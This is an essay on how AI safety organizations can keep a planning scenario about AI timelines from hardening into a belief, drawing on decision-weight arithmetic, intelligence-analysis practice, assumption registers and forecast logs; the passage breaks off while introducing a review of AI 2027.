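# How AI safety organizations can keep a planning scenario from becoming a belief

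## How a planning scenario turns into an organization's belief

AI safety organizations are the companies, nonprofits, funders and public institutes that try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Much of their work takes years to produce results, so they have to choose it before anyone knows how soon AI systems will match human experts at most tasks, or how hard it will be to make those systems safe. An organization therefore usually settles on a planning scenario, a possible future that it uses to decide what to work on, whether or not it thinks that future is likely. For example, a team might prepare for AI that automates AI research by 2028, even if it thinks a later date is more likely.

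Planning around a scenario can be sensible. But staff then hire, budget and write with the scenario in mind, and after a year or two they may come to think it likely without any new evidence about it. Scenario capture is a rise in an organization's confidence in a scenario that comes from planning around it rather than from evidence. The arithmetic of planning helps explain how this can happen among careful people.

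### Credence, leverage and decision weight

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Leverage is how much more a unit of work achieves if one scenario is true than if another is. An organization finds a scenario's decision weight, the share of effort it receives, by multiplying the scenario's credence by its leverage and comparing the result with the same product for the other scenarios.

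Suppose an organization gives 20% credence to short AI timelines, in which AI able to do most human intellectual work arrives within a few years, and 80% to longer ones. It also thinks work aimed at short timelines is three times as valuable. Multiplying credence by value gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for short timelines and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for long ones, so the decision weight of short timelines is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or about 43%. If the organization assigned researchers by decision weight, 43 of every 100 would prepare for short timelines, even though it still thinks long ones are four times as likely.

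The 43% then goes into strategy documents and staffing plans, where a new employee may reasonably read it as the organization's belief. If staff come to treat it as their credence and apply the leverage again, the weight rises to 69% (0.43 × 3 = 1.29, against 0.57). One more round raises it to 87%.

The same calculation is more worrying when expressed as odds. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Tripling gives 3 to 4, and tripling again gives 9 to 4. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, an observation three times as probable under short timelines as under long ones also triples the odds. Counting the leverage twice therefore changes the odds just as real evidence would, and nobody can spot the mistake from the new figure alone.

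The damage from the slip depends on how the organization divides its effort. A proportional split suits work with diminishing returns, where the fiftieth researcher on a scenario adds less than the first. Without diminishing returns, the organization should put everyone on the scenario with the larger product. In the example, that is long timelines before the slip (0.8 to 0.6) and short timelines after it (1.29 to 0.57), so the entire staff would move.

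In *Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin (2026) of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving starts with a rough estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that 15% of the importance of decisions about AI falls before 2029. Levin triples the weight of that period, cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third, and gets 44% for the years before 2029. He explains each step and warns that the multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong", since he adapted them from an internal survey that asked something slightly different. But he also proposes treating the weighted distribution as "the key timeline", and in this field a timeline ordinarily means a forecast. A reader who mistook the 44% for a forecast and applied the multipliers again would get 73%.

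### Why organizations plan on less likely scenarios

Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or an attack on the scale of 9/11 even when they think either unlikely, because the consequences would be so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, recommends that governments use forecasts of advanced AI for the same kind of preparation.

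AI safety organizations more often appeal to leverage. If powerful AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on its risks, so each person's work matters more. They can also target their work better, because they can already guess which companies will build the systems, what techniques those companies will use and which political leaders will be in office. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may still think much of the remaining risk lies in unusually short timelines. Delaney also argues that an organization can switch from a short-timelines plan to a longer one more easily than the reverse.

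Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, generalized the argument in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). If the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve, rising with the amount of safety progress relative to the difficulty of the problem, then extra progress helps most where the odds are about even and very little where success or failure is nearly certain. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe below 50% should therefore aim at worlds somewhat worse than expected, and someone who puts it above 50% at worlds somewhat better. Shlegeris also reports Mary Phuong's distinction between when to believe that things will go badly and when to focus effort on worlds where they do. In scenario capture, an organization treats its reasons for focusing on those worlds as reasons to believe that things will go badly.

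Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states a planning assumption: the company should act as though it may be in a pessimistic scenario, where safety is essentially unsolvable or close to it, unless it has sufficient evidence that it is not. The same document says safety research is likely to have the most impact in intermediate scenarios, where the problem is hard but can be solved with effort. The rule is about how to act, and following it doesn't require anyone to think the pessimistic scenario is likely. But because staff need evidence only to drop the assumption, not to keep it, they could easily misremember it as a belief.

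People disagree about whether work aimed at short timelines has more leverage, as well as how much more. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor point out that longer timelines give the field time to gather money, people and understanding before the critical period. They also estimate that, if humanity avoided a takeover by AI, the future would be worth 30 to 50% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 than if it did so by 2027. On that estimate, work aimed at 2027 is more valuable only if it reduces the risk of takeover by a correspondingly larger amount. They think researchers who can start now may meet that condition, but they suggest that funders focus on dates nearer 2035, and that people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover focus on timelines of ten years or more. They add that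 they might have ranked the scenarios differently if they had made the estimates on another day. Delaney lists considerations on both sides and suggests, with little confidence, acting on timelines at about the 30th percentile of one's distribution, which is earlier than one expects but not drastically so.

These differences matter a good deal to the result. For a 20% credence in short timelines, the arithmetic runs as follows.

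| Leverage of short timelines | Decision weight | Weight if staff count the leverage twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 6% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 36% |
| 3 | 43% | 69% |
| 5 | 56% | 86% |

Mistaking a decision weight for a credence does the most harm where the organization thinks it has the most leverage, which is also where it has the most reason to plan on an unlikely scenario. *What if the timelines are correct?* (Clark, 2025), written by a policy specialist at Anthropic, separates actions that help on any timeline, such as building up independent testing of AI models, from actions an organization would regret if AI came late. The second group includes security so strict that it makes life in a laboratory miserable, and loud public warnings about misuses that then fail to appear. An organization that makes this mistake can keep funding independent testing with little harm,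 but it will take the regrettable actions too readily.

### Four reasons a credence can rise

Suppose the average credence in short timelines among an organization's staff was 20% two years ago and is 35% now. Staff may have learned something, but the average can also rise because different people now work there, because the meaning of the question has changed, or because of the planning itself. A useful safeguard has to distinguish these causes, since they call for different responses and only learning is a reason to believe the new number.

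Hiring and departures can raise an organization's average credence in a planning scenario without anyone changing their mind. If eight of ten employees have a credence of 10% and two have a credence of 60%, the average is 20%. If three of the eight leave and three newcomers at 60% replace them, the average rises to 35%. Differences this large within one office are realistic. Sarma and colleagues note that even people who share an employer, a background and a body of data can disagree sharply about when advanced AI will come and how dangerous it will be. The planning scenario can contribute to this shift, because a team that recruits for short-timelines work will tend to hear from people who expect short timelines. Comparing the individual answers of those who stayed would show that their views hadn't changed, which the average alone would not show.

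Changing the question can shift a forecast more than either. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast from the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was instead when machines could fully automate all occupations, the date was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues add that framing can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays fixed. If an organization had noted the 2022 date for full automation, 2164, and a year later noted the date for machines that beat workers at every task, it would have recorded a drop of 117 years. The researchers' own answers had moved by 13 years on the task question and 48 on the occupation question, and the change of question accounts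 for the rest. The same switch can happen inside an organization without a survey, if "short timelines" means AI able to do any remote job in one year's strategy paper and AI able to write most software in the next.

Even an honest person can find it hard to separate evidence from other influences on their beliefs. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, says in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that his median date for superintelligence depended on whom he had talked with most recently. It was decades away after he talked with some colleagues and less than ten years away after he talked with others. He also reports moving toward the shorter figure after reading *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and after OpenAI released its o1 model, which suggested to him that the leading companies could change methods when the old ones stopped producing gains. The release of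 o1 was evidence, and a colleague's argument may also be a good reason to change a forecast, but an argument isn't stronger because Demski heard it most recently. An organization's projects largely determine which colleagues talk to each other, so they can influence forecasts in the same way.

The act of planning may also turn an assumption into a belief. Raymond Arnold, who runs planning workshops, describes an informal example in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024). He asked three junior researchers to plan the full solution to a level of a puzzle game before making a move, and to put a probability on each step. Each decided that the level looked impossible unless an assumption held that they would not otherwise have thought likely, and then rated that assumption at about 70%. Over three attempts each, they made nine such predictions, and all nine failed. The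 evidence is weak, since it comes from three people playing a game designed to defeat intuition, with no comparison group. A later group that included more experienced people seems to have done better. The participants were also trying to save a plan they needed, which is different from confusing a weight with a probability. Still, their credence rose because the plan required it, and they said so aloud at the time.

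Jeffrey Ladish is more hopeful that people can plan for an outcome without coming to believe it is likely. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he compares work on AI risk to a card game in which a losing player plans around the few draws that could still win, knowing that most such games end in defeat. Some readers replied that a card player can count the winning draws, but nobody can do that for AI. One worried that people who assume a workable world a few times end up living in a fantasy. Ladish is surely right that one person can keep a plan separate from a forecast. It is less clear that fifty people can do so for five years, particularly because a card player soon learns the result, while a scenario about AI may go unresolved for most of that time.

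A planning scenario can also turn into a belief that AI will come late or that the risk is low. An organization that trains students or builds a new research field has the most leverage if AI comes late, and its staff may drift toward expecting that. By Shlegeris's argument, people who think catastrophe is probable should plan on worlds better than they expect, so a pessimistic team could persuade itself that the risk is low. Intelligence agencies have both underestimated and overestimated threats. Until war began in October 1973, Israeli analysts held to their "concept" that Egypt and Syria would not attack, and in 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had weapons it turned out not to have.

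Drift also doesn't make a belief false. If staff moved from 20% to 43% through careless bookkeeping, timelines may still be short, and 43% may even be the better estimate, but the organization has no reason to think so. Forcing the figure back down to 20% would be no improvement. Staff need to look at the evidence again without factoring in leverage.

### Five practices that might catch the change

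Staff can write down a plan's assumptions and its signposts, which are observable events, named in advance, that would show an assumption is failing. They can keep a forecast log, a dated record of probability forecasts with a rule for deciding whether each came true, so that the evidence for a scenario must be recorded outside the plan. Asking the same people for the same probabilities at set intervals, called re-elicitation, helps to distinguish changes of mind from changes in staff or wording. An organization can assign a red team to attack the plan or work from a rival scenario, so that it is someone's job to consider the future everyone else has stopped thinking about. It can also rotate the planning scenario on a schedule, so that no single scenario shapes hiring, the budget and daily conversation long enough for staff to come to expect it.

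## Recording assumptions and the evidence that would overturn them

If a team writes down "We think short timelines are 20% likely, but we plan for them because our work would matter three times as much if they happened," it can check two years later what it believed and why. Memory is less reliable, because people who change their minds tend to overestimate how close their earlier view was to their current one. Intelligence agencies and military planners have developed methods for recording assumptions and for naming in advance the events that should change them.

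### The key assumptions check

US intelligence agencies teach structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods of reasoning that leave a record others can inspect. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* divides one of these, the key assumptions check, into four steps. Analysts first write down their current conclusion where everyone can see it. They then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold. Next, they ask why each premise must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions. Finally, they keep only the premises the conclusion needs and note what information would undermine each one. The exercise takes an hour or two and is most useful at the start of a project.

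*Key Assumptions Check* applies the method to the 2002 hunt for a sniper around Washington. Investigators were looking for a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. Listing these claims separately shows that the evidence for them varied widely. A credible witness had reported the van, but the Washington suburbs had more than 70,000 white vans, and no evidence ruled out a gunman without military training. The sniper was a Black man with an accomplice, and they used a blue Chevrolet. The example is persuasive partly because we now know the answer, but an investigator at the time would still have had to decide which doubtful claims to drop.

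The check needs some adjustment for a planning scenario. It is meant for premises that analysts take to be true, whereas staff who give a scenario 20% already think it is probably false. If asked whether it could be wrong, they will say yes and carry on. They should check the premises that justify planning on it anyway: that the credence is about 20%, that the leverage is about three, and that work done now would be useful if the scenario came true. If the leverage were only one, more than half the people assigned to the scenario should be doing something else.

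Unstated premises are harder to find. Lessonist's *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar* (2026), a blog summary of a planning handbook, recommends searching a plan for the words "will" and "must", which often mark the point where the writer stopped treating the future as uncertain. In an AI safety strategy, "AI will automate research by 2028" may state as fact something the writer thinks is only 20% likely. Language models can help with the search. *Key Assumptions Check* describes a 2025 trial in which Scott Roberts had GPT-4 read an intelligence report in pieces. The model found about 30 assumptions of varying quality, but it often missed supporting evidence elsewhere in the report. Current models can read the whole report at once, which should reduce that problem.

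### Load-bearing assumptions and signposts

As the Cold War ended, RAND developed a related method for the US Army. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organization's plans. They deliberately leave truth out of the definition because people disagree about which of their judgments are facts. They worry most about judgments that have "ossified" into facts. A planning scenario therefore belongs on the list of assumptions whether or not anyone thinks it likely.

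Planners using the method first look for the important assumptions, those without which the plan would have to change substantially. Dewar calls these "load-bearing" in a later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*. Planners then work out which of them could fail within the period the plan covers and define signposts for those. Finally, they choose some actions to make an assumption hold or fail, and others to prepare for its failure.

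The Army assumed in its draft doctrine that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, but its operations would stay the same if it fought alone, so by this test the assumption wasn't important. The doctrine also depended on long-range weapons working, which nobody had written down. Dewar and colleagues found 15 stated and eight unstated assumptions in the doctrine, and of the examples they published, only the unstated ones were arguably important. An organization that lists its assumptions in a strategy paper may therefore have left out the important ones.

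A US Army handbook for red teams, *RT Handbook v6*, describes a way to measure how much of a plan depends on an assumption. The red team lists the plan's main tasks, notes which assumptions each task needs, and counts how often each assumption appears. An AI safety team with 14 projects and a 43% decision weight on short timelines would expect about six of them to depend on short timelines. If ten do, the plan relies on short timelines more than the 43% weight justifies, and the team can see this without asking anyone what they believe.

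Signposts are harder to write than assumptions. Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to be unambiguous and genuine, meaning nobody staged it to mislead. When Army planners imagined the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman, they found that no single intervention would show that this had happened, and even seven in a row might not. They would have had to decide beforehand what combination of events would count.

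Dewar and colleagues also describe a success at the oil company Shell, taken from a book by Peter Schwartz. In the 1980s Shell was considering a very expensive gas platform that would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Prices depended in part on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet share of the market to 35%. Shell's planners asked what kind of Soviet leadership might cause Europe to drop the limit, and named Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan among the people to watch. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The story shows how specific a signpost can be, but Schwartz doesn't say how many signposts proved useless.

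People can also replace a signpost with a new one after it appears. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay in which Davis, a longtime CIA analyst, recalls a supervisor's account of the weeks before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. The supervisor's analysts had agreed not to sound the alarm until they saw a certain event, X. When X happened, they decided to wait for Y, and after Y they waited for Z, by which time the war had begun. They had chosen the events but hadn't committed to what they would conclude from them. An AI safety team whose staff have built careers around a scenario could do the same, always finding a reason why the latest disappointing result doesn't count against it.

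Dewar and colleagues wrote that nothing done in the short term could "prove" that the method works, and they judged it by whether planners found it useful. That is a weak test, because a team might find its list of assumptions very useful and still gradually come to believe its planning scenario.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Iraq turned out to have neither the weapons nor the program. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that these judgments were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*).

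The committee unanimously concluded, in a finding the Acronym Institute reprinted, that analysts had engaged in "layering" in a few significant cases, building an assessment on earlier judgments without carrying forward the uncertainty in them. Suppose an analyst makes three judgments in sequence, each with an 80% chance of being right if the ones before it are. An analyst who treats the first two as settled will report 80%, although the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

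The Silberman-Robb Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to investigate the failure, also found layering when it reported in March 2005. It faulted the agencies for not making clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions instead of good evidence. They had little evidence, and the CIA had no human source in Iraq reporting on these weapons after UN inspectors left in 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. Charles Robb, the commission's co-chair, said in PBS's *Inaccurate Intelligence* that an assumption that was reasonable at first had "hardened into what was believed to be intelligence".

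The commission also found that analysts had demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. Anthropic likewise keeps its pessimistic planning assumption until there is evidence against it, but uses the assumption only to decide how to act. The analysts in 2002 applied the same rule to what they believed, so a lack of evidence for the weapons could no longer count against the assumption that Iraq had them.

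The Iraq case shows how an assumption can stop being labeled as one when it passes from one document to the next, but it doesn't show how planning can make people think a scenario more likely. The analysts had thought the weapons likely from the start, whereas scenario capture at an AI safety organization can begin with a scenario that staff think unlikely.

The CIA official Douglas MacEachin had already promoted "linchpin analysis", which required analysts to spell out the assumptions underlying an argument. The agency taught the method in 1996 and 1997, according to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023). Five years later, the analysts working on Iraq still didn't make their assumptions clear.

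The political scientist Robert Jervis thought the usual account of the failure was too simple. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argued that the analysts' inferences were wrong but more plausible at the time than the alternatives, because Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons before and had obstructed inspectors. He thought better methods would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed. If he is right, recording assumptions can make an organization's confidence more accurate without making its best guess correct.

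Political pressure is another possible explanation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the shift between earlier assessments and the October estimate suggests, but does not prove, undue influence on the agencies. The commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence. Writing down assumptions would be a weak defense against such pressure, because the people listing them would be under it too. An AI safety organization whose main funder favors one scenario has a similar problem.

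Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. It defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments as conclusions drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts must state an assumption when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and they must explain what would follow if it proved wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change their judgment. An AI safety organization could adopt these rules almost unchanged, but it would also need a separate label for decision weights, which are neither information nor judgments about what will happen.

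### Evidence on structured analytic techniques

The agencies adopted these techniques widely after the Iraq failure without finding out whether they worked. In a 2016 RAND study, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that no agency they contacted routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. They then reviewed three small samples of intelligence papers.

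| Sample | Papers | Papers showing use of a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

Of the 63 papers, 18 showed use of a technique, and the reviewers describe only one as built around a key assumptions check. Its writers identified four assumptions behind a widely held view, weighed the evidence for and against each, and considered what would follow if each were wrong. Many of the National Intelligence Council's papers listed key assumptions at the beginning but offered no alternative hypotheses. Their writers labeled the assumptions, as Directive 203 requires, but did not test them.

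Artner and colleagues thought that papers using the techniques covered a wider range of outcomes and separated assumptions from judgments more clearly. But they judged quality by their own reading and knew which papers used the techniques. Better analysts may also have been more likely to use them. The study didn't measure whether the papers' conclusions were correct.

Stephen Coulthart's *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* surveyed 80 analysts at one agency and found that a third never used the techniques. Almost everyone in the RAND interviews said that many analysts found the techniques too slow, but Coulthart found no significant relationship between time pressure and use. Analysts who had received training used the techniques more, as did those who thought them valuable, though the second link was weaker. An AI safety organization that wants staff to keep a list of assumptions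 might therefore get better results by teaching them how than by giving them more time.

Experiments have mostly tested a different technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst makes a table with a row for each piece of evidence and a column for each hypothesis, marks which evidence fits which hypothesis, and favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) points out that the table ignores how plausible each hypothesis was to begin with. It also notes that some evidence fits several hypotheses. For example, a country might put its forces on alert either to start a war or to prevent one.

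The results are mixed. Artner and colleagues describe a 2000 study in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. In a 2004 Mitre Corporation experiment, the analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, but only among people who weren't intelligence professionals. Coulthart, however, reviewed a random sample of a large research literature and found moderate to strong evidence for the analysis of competing hypotheses, brainstorming, and devil's advocacy. He also found that weighting the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and an experiment with 21 graduate students supported that finding.

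Later trials were less favorable. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts trained in the technique were slightly less accurate than untrained colleagues who used no set method. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, improved accuracy substantially. Martha Whitesmith (2019) found that the technique had no significant effect on confirmation bias. None of these experiments tested the key assumptions check or followed an organization long enough to observe drift.

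In *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018), Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argue that structured analytic techniques are designed to correct one error without checking for its opposite. A method that reduces overconfidence may leave analysts underconfident, and nobody will notice unless someone measures both. They also doubt that dividing a problem into parts makes judgments more consistent, since each part requires a new judgment that may be wrong. Their first objection applies to AI safety. If reviewers only ask why short timelines might be less likely than staff think, they could talk a team out of a well-founded 35% estimate as easily as an unfounded one.

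Artner and colleagues also mention two experiments by Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Defenders of the techniques reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare for several futures, not to predict which will occur. AI safety organizations could say the same about their planning scenarios, but only as long as staff don't use them to make predictions. Dewar and colleagues recommend preparing for an assumption's failure by describing a fictional world in which it has failed. A team that does this should record its credences beforehand.

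### A register entry for an AI safety team

A register has one entry for each assumption the plan depends on. A hypothetical team with the 20% credence and threefold leverage used earlier might write the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | By the end of 2029, AI systems will do all the research at one or more leading AI companies, with people setting only goals and budgets |
| Credence | 20% on December 7, 2026, written down before the team discussed leverage |
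| Leverage | 3 |
| Decision weight | 43%, or 6 of 14 projects; for dividing up work, not a forecast |
| Signpost | By December 1, 2027, no AI system has answered five of ten chosen unpublished research questions to the satisfaction of the researchers who set them |
| Review date | December 1, 2027 |
| Owner | A researcher whose own projects don't depend on the assumption |

The team should also write down how likely it thinks the signpost is in each case. Suppose it gives the signpost a 20% chance of appearing if the assumption is true and a 60% chance if it is false. If the signpost appears, the odds of 1 to 4 fall by two-thirds to 1 to 12, and the credence drops to about 8%. If AI systems instead answer five of the questions, the original odds double (0.8/0.4), and the credence rises to 33%. With the leverage still at three, the decision weight becomes 20% in the first case and 60% in the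 second. The team has therefore decided a year ahead whether it will run about three projects on short timelines or about eight, depending on the result, and it would be harder for its staff to wait for another sign, as the CIA analysts did in 1973.

The owner can also use the entry to check a new figure that a colleague proposes. Moving from 20% to 35% roughly doubles the odds, so the colleague should be able to point to evidence that is about twice as likely if the assumption is true as if it is false. The owner should be especially suspicious of a proposal to move to exactly 43%, because the colleague may have copied the figure from the wrong row.

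To prevent layering, anyone who copies the 43% into a budget or a grant application should copy the 20% with it. The team can keep the register short by including only assumptions that would change several projects if they were wrong, though Dewar and colleagues advise keeping an assumption when in doubt. A signpost like this one provides only one forecast result a year, too few to show whether the people who gave the 20% are good at forecasting.

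## Forecast logs that put a scenario to the test

A forecast log supplements a yearly signpost with smaller questions that resolve within months. If planning on short timelines has made staff think they are more likely, staff will probably also expect too much of next year's AI systems. That error can show up in the log long before anyone learns when AI takes over AI research.

### Choosing questions and recording answers

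Staff find questions by working backward from the planning scenario. For example, they ask what should have happened by the middle of 2027 if AI is going to do all the research at a leading company by the end of 2029. Then they ask what someone who expects slower progress would predict for the same date. They keep the events that are more likely under one scenario than the other, because an event that is 90% likely under both can't favor either one.

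For example, a team might ask whether METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, will publish an estimate by June 30, 2027 that AI is speeding up progress at some leading company by a factor of at least 2.5. Suppose the team thinks this is 60% likely if its short-timelines scenario is right and 25% likely if it is wrong. With a 20% credence in the scenario, its forecast should be 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 32%. A colleague who reports a 20% credence but forecasts 50% has made a mistake somewhere, because a 50% forecast implies a credence of about 71%. The team can spot this inconsistency before any question resolves.

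Good questions for a forecast log may be scarce. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, argued in 2026 that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect complications hardly disagree about what will happen before very capable general AI arrives. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, replied that there would be plenty of evidence before then, but that it would take care to interpret. He worried that people wouldn't change their minds without an obvious sign.

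Each question also needs a resolution rule precise enough that two careful people would reach the same verdict. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review that autumn, reported a score of 80% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, while the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, later reported 74.5% for the same model. The higher figure probably comes from letting the model attempt each problem several times, and a rule that specified the test setup would have settled which score to use. Vague words cause similar trouble. *AI 2027* said that companies would update their models "frequently", and a reader complained to the AI Futures Project that this could mean anything from daily to every few months.

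Staff should write down their probabilities privately, before they discuss the question or look at the decision weights, because once a director has said 70%, it is hard to find out what anyone else thought. Someone whose projects don't depend on the answers should decide how each question resolved.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

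Grouping forecasts by their stated probability splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

Outcome variance is ō(1 − ō), where ō is the share of all the events that happened. A forecaster who knew only that share and gave it as every answer would get this score. Discrimination is the average squared gap between ō and the share that happened within each group, so it is large when a team gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability the team stated for a group and the share of that group that happened. Both averages weight each group by its size.

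Suppose a team gives ten events an 80% chance each, and six happen. It gives ten others a 20% chance each, and two happen. Eight of the 20 events happened, so the outcome variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The two groups' rates, 0.6 and 0.2, are each 0.2 away from the overall rate of 0.4, so the discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. The 80% forecasts were 0.2 too high and the 20% forecasts were right, so the calibration error is the average of 0.2² and 0, or 0.02. The Brier score is 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.22. This team can tell likely events from unlikely ones, but it is overconfident about the likely ones.

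A log without probabilities can't support this kind of analysis. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the coming year, has graded 69 of its forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be excellent if the forecasters had thought the events 30% likely, but poor if they had thought them 90% likely.

### Testing one scenario against another

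Suppose each of ten milestones has an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year under the planning scenario and a 50% chance under its rival. By Bayes' rule, each milestone that happens multiplies the odds on the planning scenario by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If five happen and five don't, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.6⁵ × 0.4⁵, or about 0.11. A 20% credence in the planning scenario (odds of 1 to 4) then falls to about 3%.

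| Milestones that happen | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 3% |
| 6 | 0.43 | 10% |
| 7 | 1.7 | 30% |
| 8 | 6.9 | 63% |
| 9 | 27 | 87% |

Each additional milestone multiplies the odds by four, so the team's credence rises from 10% at six milestones to 63% at eight. A dispute over how a single milestone resolved can therefore matter a great deal.

The calculation assumes that the milestones are independent once we know which scenario is true. AI milestones rarely are, because the same computing power, algorithms and investment drive most of them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scores his forecasts from August 2025. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. On a competitive programming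 test, he had expected 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. He traces much of the error to one decision, to place his forecasts about halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it. Counting the two misses as independent would therefore overstate the evidence they provide.

As a rough correction, the team can estimate how many independent tests the milestones are worth. If ten milestones are worth only three, the team can raise the likelihood ratio to the power of 3/10, which turns 0.11 into 0.51 and lowers the 20% credence to 11% instead of 3%. Nobody can know the right number exactly, but a team that chooses it before the results arrive can't adjust it later to protect a favorite scenario.

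The test also compares only the scenarios that the team wrote down. If two of the ten milestones happen, the result very strongly favors the rival scenario, even though its prediction of five was also far off. The team would then need a third scenario.

### Looking for a lean toward the planning scenario

A team can also check whether its errors tend to favor the scenario it plans on. To do this, staff phrase or code each question so that "yes" is the answer that fits the planning scenario, then subtract the share of questions that resolved "yes" from the average forecast. In the earlier example, the average forecast was 50% and 40% of the events happened. If all 20 questions were coded this way, the team's forecasts leaned ten percentage points toward its scenario.

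With 20 questions, that could easily be luck. The gap between a single forecast and its outcome has a standard deviation of up to 0.5, so the average over N independent questions has a standard error of up to 0.5/√N. For 20 questions that is 11 points, which is larger than the lean itself. For 100 it is five points, so a ten-point lean reaches the usual threshold of two standard errors. But with 100 questions, a team with a true ten-point lean would cross that threshold only about half the time, and it would need about 200 for an 80% chance of detecting the lean.

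Those numbers are large for a small nonprofit but not unreasonable, and a Canadian intelligence unit scored more than a thousand of its analysts' forecasts. Correlated errors are the bigger obstacle. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.05, 100 questions provide about as much information as 17 independent ones.

A surprise shared by most forecasters can also hide a team's bias or make an unbiased team look biased. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. Over that period, a team whose planning had biased it toward short timelines might have looked well calibrated, while a careful team without that bias might have seemed biased toward long ones.

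Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes an annual public survey designed partly to track the view of the future in *AI 2027*. A team that answers the same questions can compare its errors with those of other respondents, and the effect of a surprise that hit all the forecasters will largely cancel out. If staff who work on the short-timelines scenario give probabilities ten points higher than colleagues who don't, the difference needs explaining, although the higher group may turn out to be right.

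### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, with Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027, and within about a year its AI is much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. In one of the two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The scenario includes dozens of dated claims about test scores, revenue, computing power and politics.

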